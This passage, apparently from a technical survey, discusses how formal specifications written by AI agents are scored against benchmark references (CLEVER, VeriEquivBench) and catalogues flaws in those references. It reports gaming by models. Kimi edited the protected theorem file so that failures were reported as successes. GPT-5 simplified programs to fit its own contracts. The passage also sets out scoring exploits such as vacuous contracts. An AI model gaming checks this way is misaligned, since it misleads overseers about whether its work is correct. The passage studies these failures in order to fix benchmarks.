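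The table shows how many tasks each agent succeeded on in at least one run. A specification is "defensible" if the agent judged it a reasonable reading of the description in its comparison, whether or not it matched the reference.

| Agent | Defensible specification | Proved equivalent to the reference | Program proved against the reference | Solved end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 159 | 67 | 104 | 59 |
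| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 105 | 56 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 77 | 35 |

The best end-to-end result rose from 1 task to 59, though the agents used newer models, better tools and much more time than the systems in the original evaluation. Claude had an additional run with a different prompt.

The gap between the first two columns is more informative about equivalence as a scoring rule. By its own assessment, Claude wrote a defensible specification for nearly every task, but it could prove fewer than half of them equivalent to the reference. Weak proving ability explains little of the gap. In Claude's first run, 59 specifications passed and only 4 attempts ran out of time. Claude attributed the failure to the reference alone in 66 cases, to its own specification alone in 9 and to both in 1, and it reported two defensible readings in 22.

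After combining Claude's runs and inspecting the results, Sosso and colleagues arrived at the following totals:

| Verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude proved equivalence to a sound reference | 65 |
| The reference is arguably wrong | 80 |
| The reference depends on a faulty helper function | 1 |
| The reference is sound, but Claude's specifications read the task differently | 13 |
| Claude produced no valid specification | 2 |

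A model that attributes its own failures to the reference is not a neutral judge, so the finding that 80 references are flawed needs other support. The results from GPT-5.4 and Kimi provide some, because the verdicts did not rely on them. At least one of the two models marked the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 tasks with a flawed reference or helper, and also in 8 of the 80 sound tasks, mostly where two readings were defensible. The CLEVER team wrote the references and accepted every finding, which is stronger evidence.

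Comparing specifications exposed many more of these flaws than proving programs did. When Claude tried to verify programs, it reported a flawed reference in 44 tasks, but in another 34 it proved a program correct against a flawed reference. It was more likely to do this when the flaw made the reference too weak (13 of 17 tasks) than in the other tasks (21 of 64).

### How the references went wrong

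Sosso and colleagues sorted the errors into 12 types. Five references had errors of two types, so the counts in the table add up to 85.

| Type of error | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "P and Q" in place of "if P, then Q" | 15 | Entry 49 requires a modulus p to be positive instead of assuming it, so it allows no output at p = 0 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | Entry 93 should swap the case of letters, but returning the text unchanged passes |
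| "For all" covers inputs where the condition is impossible | 7 | Entry 155 counts even digits by a recurrence that has no case for 0 |
| Natural-number arithmetic loses information | 4 | In entry 153, subtraction stops at 0, so negative scores become 0 |
| Reading past the end of a list gives a default value | 4 | Entry 66 requires 0 = 65 for the empty string |
| Mismatched number types | 3 | Entry 100 requires a list of negative length when n is negative |
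| An "or" that is too easy to satisfy | 3 | In entry 12, the result need not be the longest element |
| A claim of existence that is always true | 2 | In entry 34, the empty list passes |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | Entry 94 uses the smallest prime instead of the largest |
| Missing constraint | 8 | In entry 79, most digits of a binary number need not be 0 or 1 |
| Missing edge case | 4 | Entry 104 filters numbers by their digits and wrongly keeps 0 |
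| Extra or excessive constraint | 2 | Entry 71 sets a tolerance too small for an answer rounded to two decimals |

The first eight types are mistakes in expressing a requirement in Lean, and they affect 48 of the 80 references. The most common is confusing the two ways of reading a contract described earlier. If the author writes P ∧ Q instead of P ⇒ Q, the specification is impossible to satisfy wherever P is false. Sosso and colleagues suggest checking for these patterns automatically as people write the references.

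Claude's own specifications rarely had such mistakes. Most of their errors were missing constraints, and a prompt with guidelines on writing specifications reduced the number of faulty specifications from 10 to 2.

Four tasks are impossible to complete because of parts of the benchmark that the model can't change. Proving correctness for entry 123 would essentially prove the Collatz conjecture, and proving it for entry 39 would require showing that there are infinitely many Fibonacci primes. The other two are entry 160, which has a faulty helper, and entry 32, which requires finding a root of a polynomial.

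### When both readings are defensible

In 13 tasks the reference was sound, but Claude interpreted the description differently. Entry 30 is to return the positive numbers in a list. For [3, −1, 2], Claude's specification allows only [3, 2], while the reference ignores order and also allows [2, 3]. Entry 0 is a true-or-false question about pairs of numbers in a list. If the list is too short to contain a pair, the reference accepts either `true` or `false`, but Claude's specification requires `false`.

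These two specifications are stronger than their references, so a strength check would accept them, but an equivalence check rejects them. Using equivalence as a training reward would teach a model to guess which details the reference leaves open.

The direction of the mismatches varies by model. In the first run, 15 of Claude's 22 mismatched specifications were stronger than the reference, 1 was weaker and 6 were neither. Kimi's were also more often stronger (22) than weaker (7), while GPT-5.4's were more often weaker (12) than stronger (4). A check that only required a specification to be at least as strong as the reference would therefore accept most of Claude's and Kimi's mismatches but few of GPT-5.4's, even when the models' readings are equally reasonable.

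About half of the differences that Sosso and colleagues classified concern edge-case inputs, such as empty lists or negative numbers. Many others concern the form of the output, including its order.

A prompt with guidelines and test cases increased the number of defensible specifications for all three agents, but the number that Claude proved equivalent to the reference fell from 59 to 56. Claude then wrote specifications for several readings of each of the 105 tasks it had not matched with the guided prompt. Only 15 of these 290 specifications were equivalent to the reference, and they covered 11 tasks.

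Sosso and colleagues recommend resolving the ambiguity before scoring, with more precise descriptions, fixed types or a step in which a model looks for alternative readings. This seems better than accepting every stronger specification, because some are impossible to satisfy. In entry 32, the agents' specifications required an exact root, which is a natural reading of the description, but the reference allows a small error that the description never mentions. No program can meet the agents' specifications, because the benchmark requires it to return a rational number and polynomials such as x³ + 2 have no rational root.

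### What an equivalence proof cannot exclude

Hiding the reference prevents copying only if the model was not trained on it. CLEVER has been public since 2025, so newer models' training data may include its references.

Sosso and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain the flaws they found, because a model that copied the references would have reproduced their errors instead of flagging them. They also tested GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff precedes CLEVER's release, on 16 randomly chosen tasks. It flagged the reference as wrong in 7 of the 9 flawed tasks and in none of the other 7. This supports the list of flaws, but it doesn't rule out copying in the successful equivalence proofs. Sosso and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to CLEVER could have raised the number of those proofs.

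A model can also make the same mistake as the reference without having seen the reference. GPT-5.4 did so in two tasks and Kimi in one, and Lean accepted all three equivalence proofs. In one of these tasks, entry 97, the reference gets the last digit of negative numbers wrong. Such mistakes are easy to make independently, so they are weak evidence of copying. In another of these tasks, entry 95, GPT-5.4 recognized the error only in a later run that supplied test cases.

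A model can still restate its code as a specification when equivalence is required. In problem 53, the model's specification defines the result as x + y, and its program returns x + y. This is harmless for addition, but in a harder task with one correct output per input, a model could use a complete algorithm as its specification. That specification would be equivalent to a reference that describes the result in a few lines, so it would be correct but hard for a person to review. If the task allows several outputs, restating one algorithm usually fails because the specification becomes too strict.

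CLEVER's final correctness proof against the reference limits the benefit of restating code, and the penalty in the AuXSpec reward discourages it more directly.

The model could also change the theorem it had to prove. In early runs of the audit, Kimi often edited parts of the Lean file that it was supposed to leave alone. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem or rewrote a fixed specification, and some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then added an automatic check that restores the original text and rejects new axioms. Any benchmark that lets a model edit the file containing the theorem needs a similar check.

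When a search for an equivalence proof fails, Nair and colleagues record the result as inconclusive. A training reward that counted that result as a failure would favor specifications that are easy to compare with the reference, which may not be the clearest ones.

### Comparing the specification with the code

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, avoid flawed references by not using any. Their benchmark has 2,389 problems, and a model writes both a Dafny program and its contract. To earn the "equivalence score", the pair must pass two checks:

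1. Dafny proves that the program satisfies the contract.
2. Dafny verifies a short test method, which picks an arbitrary output, assumes that it satisfies the contract, calls the program and asserts that the two outputs are equal.

In one example, a function returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition only requires the result to be at least a. For a = 1 and b = 3, the postcondition allows a result of 1 but the function returns 3, so the second check fails.

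The second check proves that the contract allows at most one output for each input, which the certificates of strength by Silva and colleagues also prove. The check does not depend on the program's body, although Zeng and colleagues describe this as comparing the contract with the code.

Like those certificates, the score therefore penalizes contracts that rightly leave a choice open. This affected one of the repairs that Zeng and colleagues made to an older benchmark. The method in question looks for the first odd number in an array and returns whether it found one, along with an index. The original contract left the index open when there was no odd number. To pass the check, the researchers added the requirement that the index must then equal the array's length, which is what the code returns.

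In three older Dafny benchmarks, between 43% and 76% of the items earned the score. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence of poor specifications, but some of the failures may be good contracts for tasks with several correct outputs, and others may be failed proofs. When Silva and colleagues tested the check on their own data, it rejected all the weak contracts but passed only 453 of the 587 strong ones.

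A contract with the precondition `false` would also pass both checks, because each check assumes the precondition. Silva and colleagues test for contradictory assumptions in their version, but can miss some.

A more serious problem is that the model chooses both sides of the comparison, so it can write a simpler program and describe it exactly. On newly composed problems, GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the three main models, at 2.65% with four attempts per problem. Zeng and colleagues report that these solutions often simplified the program and did not do what the user asked.

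One problem asks for the number of ways to arrange players in a tournament bracket. The generated program returns 2^(n−1) for n players, and its contract requires that value. But 2^(n−1) is the number of possible results for the n − 1 matches in a fixed bracket, so the program satisfies its contract but solves a different problem. CLEVER would reject this contract because the reference specification describes the original task.

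To catch such cases, Zeng and colleagues have one model translate the contract back into English and another score the translation against the original problem. The second model gave the tournament contract 5 points out of 100. However, the published explanation for that score discusses revenues at a ski resort instead of the tournament, so the low score is weak evidence that the model detected the mismatch. Without a reference specification, checking that a contract matches the original task depends on this kind of judgment or on the user reading the translation.

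### Scoring rules and the exploits they permit

The table applies each scoring rule to six contracts for the search task. The reference is the usual contract (P, Q), and each generated contract keeps P unless otherwise noted in its column. "Verified code" means the model supplies a program and the verifier proves that the program terminates and satisfies the generated contract. The contract "i = 0" exactly describes a program that always returns 0.

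| Scoring rule | Postcondition `true` | Precondition `false` | Postcondition `false` | Leftmost index only | i = 0 | Copy of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by the verifier | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Strength | fails | fails | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Strength with verified code | fails | fails | fails | passes | fails | passes |
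| Converse | passes | passes | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Pointwise equivalence | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Program-level equivalence (CLEVER) | fails | fails | fails, but would pass if no program could satisfy the reference | fails | fails | passes |
| At most one output, with verified code (VeriEquivBench) | fails | passes | fails | passes | passes | fails, because two outputs are correct for [4, 7, 7] |
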